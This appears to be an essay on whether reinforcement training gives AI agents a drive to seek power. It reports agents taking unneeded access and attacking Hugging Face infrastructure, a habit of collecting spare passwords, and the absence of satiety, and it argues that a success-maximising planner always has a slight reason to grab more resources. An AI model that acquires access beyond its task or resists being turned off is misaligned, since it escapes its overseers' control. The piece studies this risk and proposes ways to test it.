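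The mechanism is sound, but several things could keep it from producing a general desire for power. Keeping control of a machine after a run ends adds nothing to that run's score, so training on ten-hour tasks directly rewards only what helps within ten hours. Developers can also penalise unauthorised access when they detect it, and asking permission may then score best. And reinforcement can leave a model with several tendencies that appear in different contexts, instead of a single aim.

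Pre-training partly restrains power-seeking, but it also teaches models how ambitious characters behave. Stories might give a model the idea of taking control, and reinforcement might then make it better at doing so.

There is still little evidence about long tasks. Agents in SysAdmin rarely took more than they needed, but most of its tasks were short. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran for days and went much further, though many of them faced impossible tasks, which may explain their behavior better than the length of the run does. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on similar tasks with different time limits, then measure how often each copy takes unneeded access on a new task of fixed length. If the copies trained on longer tasks took more, even when it didn't help them, the worry would be much better supported.

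### Nothing like fullness

LeCun also replied to Russell's coffee robot example that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. This argument works if the task has a definite end and the robot can tell when it has finished.

Many tasks are less clear-cut. In the example where each machine gives an agent one more attempt, a fourth machine raises the chance of success from 87.5% to about 94%, and ten machines bring it to 99.9%. Each machine adds less than the one before, but no number makes success certain, so a planner that cares only about its chance of success always has a slight reason to take another. If each machine carried a penalty equal to one percentage point, the planner would stop at six, because the sixth adds about 1.6 points and the seventh only 0.8.

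Satiety usually limits how much an animal seeks, without the animal having to calculate when to stop. This bodily limit can fail, as it does in addiction, but a model doesn't have one at all. The argument that models won't seek power because they don't get hungry is therefore incomplete, because they also lack satiety.

Ordinary reward training doesn't make up for this. Suppose the score is the money an agent earns. Because group relative policy optimization compares attempts only with one another, training keeps pushing the agent to earn more, however much it already earns.

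A pass-or-fail score removes that pressure once every attempt passes. But a habit of picking up spare passwords on the way to a pass can survive training, as other harmless habits can. To discourage it, developers would have to mark the excess as a fault. Describing a penalty in the prompt may not be enough, since small models in the set-point tests sometimes overshot despite one.
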